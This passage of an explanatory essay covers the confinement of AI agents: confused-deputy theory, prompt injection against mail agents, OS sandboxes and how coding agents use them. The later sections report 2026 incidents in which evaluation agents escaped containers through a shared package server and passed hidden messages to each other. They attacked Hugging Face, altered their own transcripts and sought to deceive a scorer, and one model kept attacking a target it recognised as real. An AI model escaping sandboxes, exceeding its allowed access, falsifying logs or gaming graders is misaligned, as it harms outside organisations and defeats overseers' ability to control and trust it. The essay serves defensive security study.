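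The test allows exceptions because some influence is legitimate. For example, a customer who submits a longer program to a pay-per-use compiler may owe more, so the customer's input should affect the bill. The programmer can mark the billing step as "endorsed" so that the test skips it. The mark records the programmer's decision to accept this influence, but it does not establish that the billing calculation is sound. The theorem does not cover a mistake in that decision.

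### Tracking where values came from

The paper instead proposes tracking provenance. The system labels each value with a lower bound on the owners of all the locations the program read to compute it, so a value ranks no higher than its lowest-ranking source. Before a write, the system compares the labels on the value and on the reference with the target's owner. It refuses the write if either label falls short of the owner's rank, unless the programmer has endorsed the step.

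The simpler version tracks only direct copying. It stops the attacks that use the copied number and the write through the reference in memory, because the attacker's low label travels with the data. It misses the true-or-false case, because 41 and 42 come from the deputy's own code and have a high label. This version is guaranteed to prevent attacks only if programs are restricted, though the restrictions are slightly weaker than those capabilities need.

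Full provenance also tracks how branch conditions affect writes. When a program enters a branch, the system applies the condition's label to every write inside it, then restores the earlier label when the branch ends. Rajani and colleagues prove that, apart from endorsed steps, this prevents all confused-deputy attacks in their language, whatever the code or initial memory.

| What the attacker controls | Access control | Capabilities | Copying tracked | Full provenance |
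|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference to the target | succeeds | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| The value copied to the target | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |
| A condition that selects the value | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | stopped |
| The value written through a reference already in memory | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |

Full provenance takes more computing time and also halts harmless programs. In one of the paper's examples, which has no attacker, a low-ranking value determines which of two numbers goes into a higher-ranking location, and the system blocks the write.

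### A language model with several capabilities

The theorem is about a tiny formal language, and Rajani and colleagues do not discuss language models. Applying it to agents is therefore an inference, though the parallel is close.

Hardy's solution depends on the compiler using each capability for its proper purpose. A programmer wrote one instruction that sends statistics to the statistics file and another that sends debugging output to the user's file, and user input changes neither. A language model has no such fixed instructions. It chooses which capability to use and what to send through it based on all the text it has received, including text from strangers.

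In the rebuilt mail assistant, an injected message can't add a recipient because the harness has a reference only to the supplier's address. Hardy's solution offers this protection.

The injected message can still change what the reply says. Suppose the supplier asks whether to ship 40 boxes or 400, and the user wants 40, but the stranger's message leads the model to answer 400. The reply depends on what the stranger wrote, so the no-control condition fails. The stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, so the direct-write condition fails too. By the paper's definition, this is a confused-deputy attack, even though the assistant used only the references it was supposed to have and replied to the right person.

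More references bring more risk. Suppose the user also wants a reply to a rival supplier, and the harness adds a reference for that reply as entry 22. The stranger's text may now lead the model to send one supplier's prices to the other. The model selects a reference by its number, and anyone can write "22" in an e-mail. The harness then supplies the authority for the selected entry, so a number in the table works much like a file name did at Tymshare. Keeping the table short limits the damage, but the model can still use an entry for a purpose the user didn't intend.

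If the paper's restrictions were applied to an agent, a model that had read a stranger's text could not hold any reference that would let it change something the stranger couldn't. Running the model twice, as in the previous section, nearly achieves this for outgoing mail, because the run that reads the stranger's message can't send any. But the reply has to depend on the supplier's message, so somebody must endorse that influence. A programmer can write a formula that yields only legitimate amounts for a compiler's bill, but no such formula exists for a free-text letter. The harness could let the model choose only between 40 and 400 and ask the user to confirm, but this would make the assistant much less convenient.

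Provenance is also hard to apply inside a model, because nobody can reliably trace which input words shaped which output words. The cautious approach is to put the stranger's label on everything the model writes after reading their message, but full provenance would then block the reply entirely. Provenance systems for agents therefore track values in ordinary code outside the model.

### Two cases from 2026

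Meta offered an AI-assisted tool that people locked out of their Instagram accounts could ask to email them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that outsiders used the tool to reset passwords on accounts they did not own. The system sent the link to the requester's email address without checking that it matched the one on the account.

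The outsiders had no authority over these accounts, but they misused Meta's authority to reset its users' passwords. This is a case of explicit designation and is very close to Hardy's. The requester named the account and the address, and the system supplied the right to act.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, with 20,225 people affected. The true number may be smaller because Meta's count may include people who reset their own passwords, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*. The intruders defaced accounts that included those of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force (Krebs on Security, 2026). Accounts with two-factor authentication had a further barrier that did not depend on the support tool.

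*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, describes hackers tricking a chatbot, while Meta maintains in its letter that the tool worked as intended and that the bug was in a separate code path. Meta has an interest in defending its AI product, but the two accounts are compatible. The model passed on a request it should not have, and the ordinary code that should have rejected the request did not. The code is the better place for the fix, because a check there holds whatever the model outputs.

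A narrower reference would have made that check unnecessary. If the tool could send a link only to the address already on file, an outsider who named someone else's account would just have sent the owner an unwanted e-mail. But users who have lost access to their old address would need another way to prove who they are, and a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security lists relinking a lost e-mail address among the assistant's likely jobs. Meta disabled the tool and promised to fix the address check before relaunching it.

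The other case concerns Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building AI agents. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the public record for CVE-2026-21520, states that an attacker without an account could view sensitive information over the network. Microsoft rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity and classed it as command injection, in which a program lets outside input alter a command. In the same record, an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation as of January 2026.

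Microsoft's record does not identify whose data could leak or whose authority could be misused. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that input to a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, could trigger actions connected to the agent and send customer data to an attacker's e-mail address. On that description, the misused authority belonged to the organisation that ran the agent and had connected it to its customer data and outgoing mail. The person filling in the form had no right to either. Microsoft has since patched the flaw, and Salesforce has patched a similar one in its agent product, where a public form could lead the agent to e-mail out sales leads.

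The Copilot Studio flaw combines both kinds of designation. If the attacker's text supplied the e-mail address, an agent with references only to approved recipients could not have sent anything to it. The customer data is harder to protect, because the agent already had access to it. If the organisation wants its agent to send an acknowledgement to everyone who fills in the form, the attacker becomes an approved recipient, and the agent rightly holds a reference for writing to that address. Injected text could still make the agent include other customers' records in the acknowledgement, unless the run that reads the form has no access to those records or ordinary code checks where the contents came from.

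## How operating-system sandboxes enforce a boundary

The rebuilt mail assistant was easy to confine because its harness had only a few tools and could put a small object in front of each. A coding agent can usually also run shell commands, which start compilers, package installers and test suites that other people wrote. These programs are designed to open any file by name and connect to any server. No one is going to rewrite them all to use references, so the operating system has to withhold authority from the running process.

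### A program gives up its rights

Tcpdump is a standard tool that prints network traffic as text. Its packet-reading code has a long history of security flaws, and strangers can send it packets. Watson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Capsicum* (2010), confined it by adding two lines. Capsicum is the FreeBSD extension that combines capabilities with conventional Unix access, and a program enters its sandbox like this:

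1. Tcpdump starts with all the rights of the account that runs it, and opens the device that delivers packets.
2. It calls a function named `cap_enter`. The kernel sets a flag on the process, which nothing can clear and which every process it later starts inherits.
3. From then on, the kernel refuses requests that refer to anything by a system-wide name, such as a file path, a process number or a network address.
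4. Tcpdump goes on reading packets and printing text through the file descriptors it already has.

An attacker who takes over the packet-reading code now gets only what tcpdump left open. That included the user's terminal, which would let the attacker read what the user types. Watson and colleagues therefore wrapped the terminal's descriptor in a capability, which specifies which of about 60 operations are allowed. Plain Unix descriptors allow too much for this purpose, since even a read-only one lets its holder change the file's access permissions.

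Tcpdump also lost the ability to look up the names of the machines it reported on. The lookup library opens its configuration file only when it is first used, and by then the kernel blocked access to the file. Sending the queries to a small service outside the sandbox solved this. Other programs have the same problem because many libraries delay opening files so that programs start faster.

A descriptor can also refer to a directory. A process with a capability for `/lib` can open `libc.so.7` inside it, but not `../etc/passwd`. Capsicum rejects every path containing "..", even a harmless one. Otherwise, two cooperating sandboxes could escape their part of the directory tree by moving directories while the kernel was checking a path.

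A process that calls `cap_enter` keeps its memory and open files, including any files the programmer forgot about. The sandboxed version of the compression tool gzip uses a stricter method. Its main program opens the input and output files and passes their descriptors to a new process with cleared memory, which does the compressing. This change added 409 lines, or about 16 per cent, to gzip's source code. The sandboxed version at first ran faster than the original because it mistakenly didn't pass the user's compression level to the new process, which then chose the wrong algorithm.

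They also measured how much time the protection added on a 1.86 GHz server. Calling `cap_enter` took 1.2 microseconds. Reading one byte through a capability took 0.057 microseconds (9 per cent) longer than through a plain descriptor, and reading 10,000 bytes took 4 per cent longer. Creating a fresh sandbox, exchanging one message with it and closing it took 1.5 milliseconds. Sandboxing gzip added 2.37 milliseconds per run regardless of file size, so compressing a thousand tiny files one at a time would take over two seconds longer. By about 512 kilobytes, the sandboxed gzip's run time was within 5 per cent of the unsandboxed version's.

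### The broker in Chromium

When a browser starts, it can't open everything it will need later. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, interprets web pages in separate processes called renderers, which have few rights. When a renderer needs something it can't open, it sends a request to a more privileged process, the broker, which checks the request against a policy. The broker then refuses, performs the operation itself, or opens the object and passes back a descriptor.

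In 2010 Chromium had a different sandbox for each operating system, and two more for Linux. Watson and colleagues added a Capsicum version and compared the code or policy that each one needed:

| Mechanism | Lines | What a hijacked renderer could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Windows access control lists | 22,350 | The network, and files on many USB sticks |
| Linux `chroot`, which changes the visible root directory | 605 | The network, and memory shared with the window system |
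| Mac OS X Seatbelt | 560 | Font directories and some shared memory |
| SELinux, an administrator's policy for Linux | 200 | Every file in `/etc`, the terminal, other sandboxes |
| Linux seccomp, original form | 11,301 | Any file, for reading |
| FreeBSD Capsicum | 100 | Descriptors the browser passes in |

The Windows version ran each renderer under an identity that was not on any access control list. Network connections and the file system common on USB sticks did not have these lists, so this did not protect them. Most of the Windows version's 22,000 lines of code forwarded requests to the broker.

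The comparison comes from Capsicum's designers, and the line counts exclude the kernel code behind each mechanism. Capsicum needed so few lines partly because Chromium's developers had already split the browser into processes and written code to pass messages between them. Chromium's sandboxes have changed considerably since 2010.

A broker is a deputy in Hardy's sense, since it acts on names the renderer supplies, and a mistake in its policy can undo the sandbox. A file dialog that runs outside the sandbox avoids some of this risk. When the user picks a file, the dialog can pass the program a descriptor for that file alone. The user's click both selects the file and grants access to it, and the program never supplies a name.

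### System-call filters and namespaces on Linux

A program uses system calls to ask the kernel for anything beyond computation, and Linux has more than 300 of them. Linux's seccomp facility originally allowed a program only to read and write files that were already open, and to exit. Few real programs can run under this restriction, so Chromium's developers kept a trusted thread in the same process to make the other calls, which took over a thousand lines of hand-written assembly code.

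The current form lets a process install a small filter program, which the kernel runs before each system call. The filter receives the call's number and numeric arguments. A program passes a file name to the kernel as the address of a string in its memory, and the filter can't read that string. The filter can therefore block opening files altogether, but it can't allow or block particular files by name.

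On Linux, a namespace gives a process its own view of some part of the system. In a new file-system namespace, a program can access only the directories its launcher has put there, and in a new network namespace it has no connection to the outside. Bubblewrap is a tool that sets up namespaces for ordinary users. Landlock, a newer part of the kernel, lets a process restrict its own access to files without a new namespace.

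*Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines these mechanisms. In its isolated mode, a command runs in a network namespace with no connection. In another mode, a filter blocks direct network calls, so traffic has to go through a supervised proxy, a program that makes connections on the command's behalf. The combination has changed over time. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found Landlock and seccomp, while OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now gives bubblewrap and seccomp as the default.

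A filter that checks system calls as they enter the kernel can miss paths that the kernel looks up later. Watson and colleagues give the example of `fexecve`, which starts a program from a descriptor. The call takes no path, so it looks harmless, but the program file contains the path of a helper that the kernel then opens. Capsicum catches this case because its check is in the one kernel routine that looks up all paths.

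With all these mechanisms, the confined program still uses the same kernel as everything else on the machine, so a flaw in any system call that remains available may let it escape. Watson and colleagues counted 3.8 million lines of C in the FreeBSD kernel, more than ten times the size of the supervisor that Anderson considered too large to analyse.

### A second kernel, or none

gVisor, which Google developed, puts another kernel in between. It runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the confined program's system calls, and carries them out with its own code. It needs far fewer kinds of call from the real kernel, and a seccomp filter blocks the rest. An attacker would usually have to break gVisor's kernel first and then find a flaw in the few calls it can make. Each system call takes longer, though pure computation does not, and some programs fail because gVisor doesn't implement everything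 that Linux does.

A virtual machine moves the boundary down to the processor. The confined program runs on its own Linux kernel, and taking over that kernel doesn't give it control of the host. Amazon developed Firecracker to run customers' code. It is a virtual machine monitor, the program that supplies the guest with its devices. Older monitors imitate much of a desktop computer's hardware, while Firecracker offers little more than a disk, a network card and a console. Isolation still depends on the processor's virtualisation features, the part of the host kernel that manages them, and Firecracker itself. Running a second kernel also takes extra memory and start-up time.

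WebAssembly can isolate a program without a kernel inside the boundary. It is an instruction format that developers can compile C, Rust and other languages to. Each WebAssembly module has its own block of memory, and the runtime prevents it from reading or writing anywhere else. The format has no system-call instruction, and a module can call only the outside functions that its host program provides. If the host provides none, the module can only compute. Under WASI, a standard set of these functions, the host grants file access by passing a handle to a directory, much as in Capsicum. However, developers have to recompile their programs, and many existing tools won't run unchanged.

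| Design | What must work correctly | What the program can address |
|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | The host kernel | Operations on descriptors it holds |
| Linux filters and namespaces | The host kernel and the set-up code | The system calls that the filter allows |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, with the host kernel behind it | gVisor's version of the Linux calls |
| Firecracker | The processor, the host's virtualisation code and Firecracker | A few virtual devices |
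| WebAssembly | The compiler, the runtime and the functions passed in | Only those functions |

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the three levels of isolation the company uses: gVisor containers for code that runs on its servers, an operating-system sandbox for the coding agent Claude Code, and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work on the user's own computer. Anthropic chose the virtual machine partly because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. The virtual machine takes the longest of the three to start, while the operating-system sandbox adds little delay. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running agent-written code in isolated environments such as virtual machines.

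### Subtracting authority and starting without it

Most Linux and Mac sandboxes start with a process that has the user's authority, then take some of it away, so the process keeps whatever the person writing the policy overlooks. In a capability system, the process starts with no authority, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of denying access by default.

With Capsicum, a program can remove access from a process that is already running or start a new process with only the access it is given. Tcpdump does the first, and its leftover access to the terminal shows that this can leave a process with more access than intended. Gzip does the second, and its fresh process is closer to a new process in EROS, which has only what somebody deliberately passed to it. Bubblewrap's launcher can start with an empty file system and add a few directories, or start with the whole disk and hide some.

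A virtual machine can contain plenty of ambient authority. Programs inside it may read every file in it, which is safe only if the agent should have all the files and keys put there.

### Running a hostile test suite

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to run a project's tests, and someone has planted a line in one test that reads the developer's Amazon cloud keys from `~/.aws/credentials` and sends them to an outside server. The agent can trigger this without falling for a prompt injection, because running the tests is a reasonable step. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing limits in the operating system because a harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't monitor what the command's subprocesses do.

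According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and even when it is turned on, Claude Code normally runs commands without it if it can't start. An administrator can change both defaults.

With the sandbox on, the test can still read the keys. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project directory, a temporary directory and any others the user adds, but they can read nearly the whole disk. The documentation warns that no built-in list protects credential files, so the user has to name the files that commands must not read or turn on a broader block.

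Sending the keys is harder because the command can reach only a proxy, which Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no route out, and on a Mac, Seatbelt blocks direct connections. The proxy checks the requested host name against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. In the ordinary interactive mode, Claude Code asks the developer about any domain not on the list. The keys still get out if the attacker's server is on a domain the developer has already allowed. By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from a leak.

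Codex starts with the sandbox on and the network off. According to OpenAI's documentation, it can write only to the project directory and temporary directories. Under these settings, the planted line can't make Codex send anything over the network, but it could make Codex write the keys into a project file, which the developer might later publish without noticing. If the developer turns on network access, Codex can connect to any server unless the developer also turns on a separate proxy with a list of allowed domains. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's central policy for its own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

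A permitted write can also give a command more authority than it appears to. Claude Code reads settings from files in the project, and these can define hooks, which are commands it runs automatically outside the sandbox. A test that could edit those files could add a hook that later runs with the developer's full rights. Both products therefore make certain files read-only even inside the writable area. Claude Code protects its settings, shell startup files and git hooks, among others, and Codex protects the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` directories.

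### Keeping credentials outside

A command often needs a credential, for instance to download a private package. If the developer stores the token in an environment variable, a hostile test can read it. Claude Code can instead give the command a placeholder. When the command sends a request containing the placeholder, the proxy swaps in the real token, but only if the developer has approved the destination host for that token. The proxy has to decrypt the request to do this, so the developer must turn on a setting that Anthropic still calls experimental.

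The placeholder is somewhat like an entry in a C-list, because a stolen copy is useless outside the sandbox. But any command inside the sandbox that can read the placeholder can use the token at the approved hosts, for anything the token permits.

The web version of Claude Code, which runs on Anthropic's servers, also narrows the permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy for git, the tool developers use to store and share versions of their code. The git program in the sandbox has a limited credential that only the proxy accepts. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending changes to the agreed branch, and only then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. The proxy is a facet in front of the developer's GitHub account. Codex's cloud version instead provides secrets only during a set-up phase, which also has the network access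 it needs to install software, and removes them before the agent starts.

### Who can lift the restrictions

Once tcpdump enters capability mode, neither it nor the program that started it can reverse the change. A sandboxed shell command can't remove its restrictions either, but the harness is outside the sandbox and can run the next command without them. If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model may propose running it again unsandboxed. Depending on the mode, the user or a second model decides whether to allow the retry, or it runs without review. If an existing rule permits the command, the retry needs no further approval.

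The operating system enforces the boundary on each sandboxed command, but people and models decide which commands are sandboxed. Administrators can disable retries outside the sandbox, though they may still list particular commands that always run outside it. Claude Code's built-in file-editing and web tools also run outside the sandbox and are restricted only by separate permission rules. Helper programs that give the agent extra tools run outside it too. To confine everything, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

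Cowork at first ran everything inside the virtual machine, including the software that runs the model, and no outside process could make an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, users couldn't use Cowork at all. Anthropic moved the software that runs the model outside so that the assistant could still answer and help find the fault, but kept code execution inside.

### Fewer prompts, and NVIDIA's list of controls

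The companies built these sandboxes partly to reduce interruptions. Claude Code originally required permission for most actions, and users approved about 93 per cent of the requests, according to Anthropic's records. The company concluded that people pay less attention to requests the more they receive. In its internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent.

That figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped, and Anthropic published it about its own product without giving the number of users or tasks. It does suggest that most of what the agent proposed could run inside the boundary. This matters for security too, because people turn off a sandbox that blocks everyday work. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the effect on speed as minimal but gives no measurement.

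NVIDIA's security testers consider three controls mandatory for coding agents:

- **Network.** Block connections except to known, approved destinations.
- **Files.** Block writing outside the project directory.
- **Configuration.** Block the agent from changing configuration files anywhere, including inside the project, with no way for the user to approve an exception through the agent's interface.

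The testers chose these because they stop the simplest ways to steal data or run code outside the sandbox. They also recommend blocking reads outside the project, running the agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel, supplying secrets only when needed, and confining the whole development environment and its helpers.

For shell commands, the defaults of Codex and of Claude Code's sandbox come close to NVIDIA's mandatory list but differ more from its recommendations. NVIDIA advises asking the user each time an action breaks the rules, whereas a developer who approves a new domain in Claude Code normally approves it for the rest of the session. Because NVIDIA only recommends limits on reading, a product can meet all three mandatory controls and still let the hostile test read the cloud keys, as it can in Claude Code. The network control then has to stop every leak on its own, including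 leaks through destinations the developer has approved.

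## Where sandboxes have failed

The network control meant to keep the developer's cloud keys on the machine depends on the kernel, the proxy, every service the proxy allows traffic to, and the person who chose the settings. All of these have failed in practice, and people have also stopped using protections that still worked.

### Flaws in the kernel or the runtime

Agents commonly execute code in containers. A container is a group of processes that a program called the container runtime sets up with their own namespaces and filters. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so they are all exposed to the kernel's flaws.

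The container runtime is also a weak point, because it runs on the host with high privileges while handling files that the container controls. In 2019, researchers found that a malicious container could overwrite the executable of runc, the runtime that Docker uses, and take over the host. In November 2025, runc's maintainers published advisories for three more flaws that could let a container break out.

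OpenAI's technical report on a series of break-ins by its own agents describes a container escape on 19 July 2026. Agents running code in a server's container found that the machine's Linux kernel had a recently published flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They adapted an exploit for it, gained full control of the machine and moved on to other machines connected to it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the isolation that standard container runtimes provide generally too weak to serve as a security boundary on its own (cited in Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, 2026). The centre recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

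### Between the check and the use

Some early Unix sandboxes intercepted each system call, read its arguments and decided whether to allow it. But a file name is stored in the program's own memory, and the kernel reads it again after the sandbox has approved it. If another thread of the program changes the name between the two reads, the kernel opens a file that the sandbox never approved.

Tal Garfinkel described this race in *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), which drew on his work with a sandbox called Janus. In 2007, Robert Watson, who later helped design Capsicum, demonstrated attacks that exploited the race in three systems that intercepted system calls: GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG. The attacks could give a program rights it should not have had, or keep its real actions out of the audit log.

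These guards ran on every call, as Anderson's reference monitor must, but the program could still change what they had checked. Capsicum avoids this race by checking inside the kernel, and seccomp avoids it by checking only numeric arguments.

### Misconfiguration

A sandbox that works as designed can also fail because somebody set it up wrongly. Docker starts containers through a background service that normally has full rights over the host. If a container can send commands to that service, it can start a new container with access to the host's files.

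Marchand and colleagues recount a case from OpenAI's 2024 documentation for its o1 model. During a security exercise, the model scanned the network and found that the Docker service on the evaluation host was accepting commands. It used the service to start containers and read protected files, without exploiting a flaw in the kernel or in Docker.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench, described by Marchand and colleagues, to measure how well models exploit weaknesses in containers. In each of its 18 tasks, a model runs in a deliberately weakened container inside a virtual machine and must read a file outside the container. The models escaped through weaknesses that were already public, and one later model did so at least once in every task. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that the first round of tests identified no new flaws,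 but this is weak evidence about whether models can find them, because the designers had put a documented flaw in every task.

Models also found four ways out of the sandbox that the designers had left open by accident, two of which relied on default login credentials in the virtual machine. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* acknowledges that even a security-conscious team can easily leave such gaps.

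### The Java Security Manager

Java had a sandbox from its first version, and browsers used it to run programs downloaded from websites. Before opening a file or a connection, Java's library code called a component named the Security Manager to check whether the operation was allowed. In later versions, this component examined the whole chain of calls behind the request and normally blocked it if any code in the chain lacked permission. This defended against confused deputies, because untrusted code couldn't simply get trusted code to open a file for it.

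The design required a lot of work. Library authors had to put a check before each sensitive operation and mark where the library's own rights should count. Administrators had to list the permissions a program needed, including those its libraries used, in a policy file.

Java 17 marked the Security Manager for removal because, according to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), it had not been the main protection for Java on users' machines for many years, programmers had rarely used it on servers, and maintaining it took a lot of work. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley (2024) proposed making it impossible to turn on from Java 24 onward, and expected this not to affect the vast majority of applications. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* states that Java now ignores its settings and that a future release will remove its programming interface.

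Attackers found ways around Java's Security Manager over the years, but most Java programs did not use it. A fine-grained policy for an agent's tools could also go unused if somebody has to write and update it by hand for every task.

### Services that act from outside the boundary

Few programs are useful in complete isolation, so operators usually let a sandboxed program use a few outside services, such as a file broker, a proxy or a package server. Like Chromium's broker, each service has rights that the program lacks and can become a confused deputy, even while the sandbox remains intact. A common form of this attack is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker chose.

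OpenAI's research environment had this weakness. It ran models in containers, many of which had no direct access to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI hosted Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, inside its own network. It fetches packages from public registries and stores copies. The containers could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet.

On 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that referred to Google Drive files it couldn't open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory credential, which allowed them to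 write files.

The report gives this sequence of events and responses:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on Artifactory | Responders traced an alert to a security evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
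| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it became unavailable | Took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the vulnerable paths |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt server | Did not yet detect the escape |

In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios interprets the report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of handling incidents did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant.

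### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that escaped in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret string, called the flag, from the software it attacks. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

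On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that held their container. The second then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It got out by exploiting flaws in the Artifactory server, which it was permitted to use.

Agents then found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, had exposed on the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in the site's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

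One of the Artifactory flaws the agents used let them take control of the server, because the server processed part of a software package before verifying that this was safe.

The fullest account of how the agents worked together is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days in all. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to run in isolation. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

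After the shared credential was removed, the agents continued to leave messages by putting them in the names of directories on the rebuilt server. This required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Artifactory was not designed to keep its users' activity separate.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit was not exploitable. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

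METR and OpenAI differ over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR points out that within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check the transcript and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. METR therefore concludes that they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so, as METR understands it, the flags the agents already had would have passed.

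METR's explanation fits the agents' behaviour better, because answers alone would not have solved the problem the agents thought they had. METR based it on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, but had to analyse them using AI agents that it says are often unreliable. OpenAI also set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information.

The agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. Some broke out of their containers and replaced part of the software that executes tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. METR found altered outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. All the alterations it found were small tests, but METR could not rule out having missed larger ones. Watson made audit logs misleading in a similar way in 2007.

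METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the evidence on why the boundary failed comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI has an interest in emphasizing unknown flaws in another company's product rather than its own mistakes.

### Anthropic's open network

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own security evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total.

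The models were doing exercises that required them to find a flag on a fictional company's network. They were told in their instructions that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, so the models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet. Neither company noticed the mistake until the review.

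In one exercise, a fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In every run, it recognised in its reasoning that the system was real but continued. In another exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

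The remaining case involved a trusted service on the victim's side. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, because a document in the exercise contained instructions for staff to install a package of that name. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installed packages automatically to look for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into that company's infrastructure.

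Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The open network supports that description of how the boundary failed, but it explains less well why Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. This account is Anthropic's own, and in July the company was still arranging an outside review by METR.

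### Would better configuration have been enough?

If someone had tested the network from inside the environment before the first run of Anthropic's evaluations and closed the open route, these six break-ins would almost certainly not have happened.

There is also a good case for this view of the OpenAI incident. The company gave many workloads the same credential, let an evaluation continue after an alert, and ran a kernel with a published flaw. Other organisations' mistakes also contributed. On their way to Hugging Face, the agents ran code in a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code there, and that Modal's own isolation had held (quoted in Willison, 2026).

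After the outage in early July and before the attack, OpenAI closed the paths it knew about and restricted the kinds of request that agents could send to Artifactory. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI attributes the escape to a separate flaw that nobody had known about. Better settings can't repair an unknown flaw in a service that the program is allowed to use, so the operator can only remove the service or limit what it can do.

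The incident could instead mean that every service a sufficiently skilled agent can reach becomes part of the boundary. OpenAI comes close to this view in its own lessons, accepting that blocking direct internet access is not enough if a program can reach and exploit shared services. Artifactory had been part of the trusted computing base from the start, because the rule against internet access held only as long as Artifactory behaved correctly. OpenAI had treated it mainly as a way to supply packages, and persistent agents that shared their findings then examined it far more thoroughly than its operators had.

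This doesn't mean that every service will give way. OpenAI's outbound controls refused the direct connection on 9 July, and its report describes agents taking over a virtual machine from the inside, not breaking out of one. Artifactory was an easier target because it accepted many kinds of request, had its own access to the internet and served all the agents at once. (How much further greater intelligence would change this is a question for a later section.)

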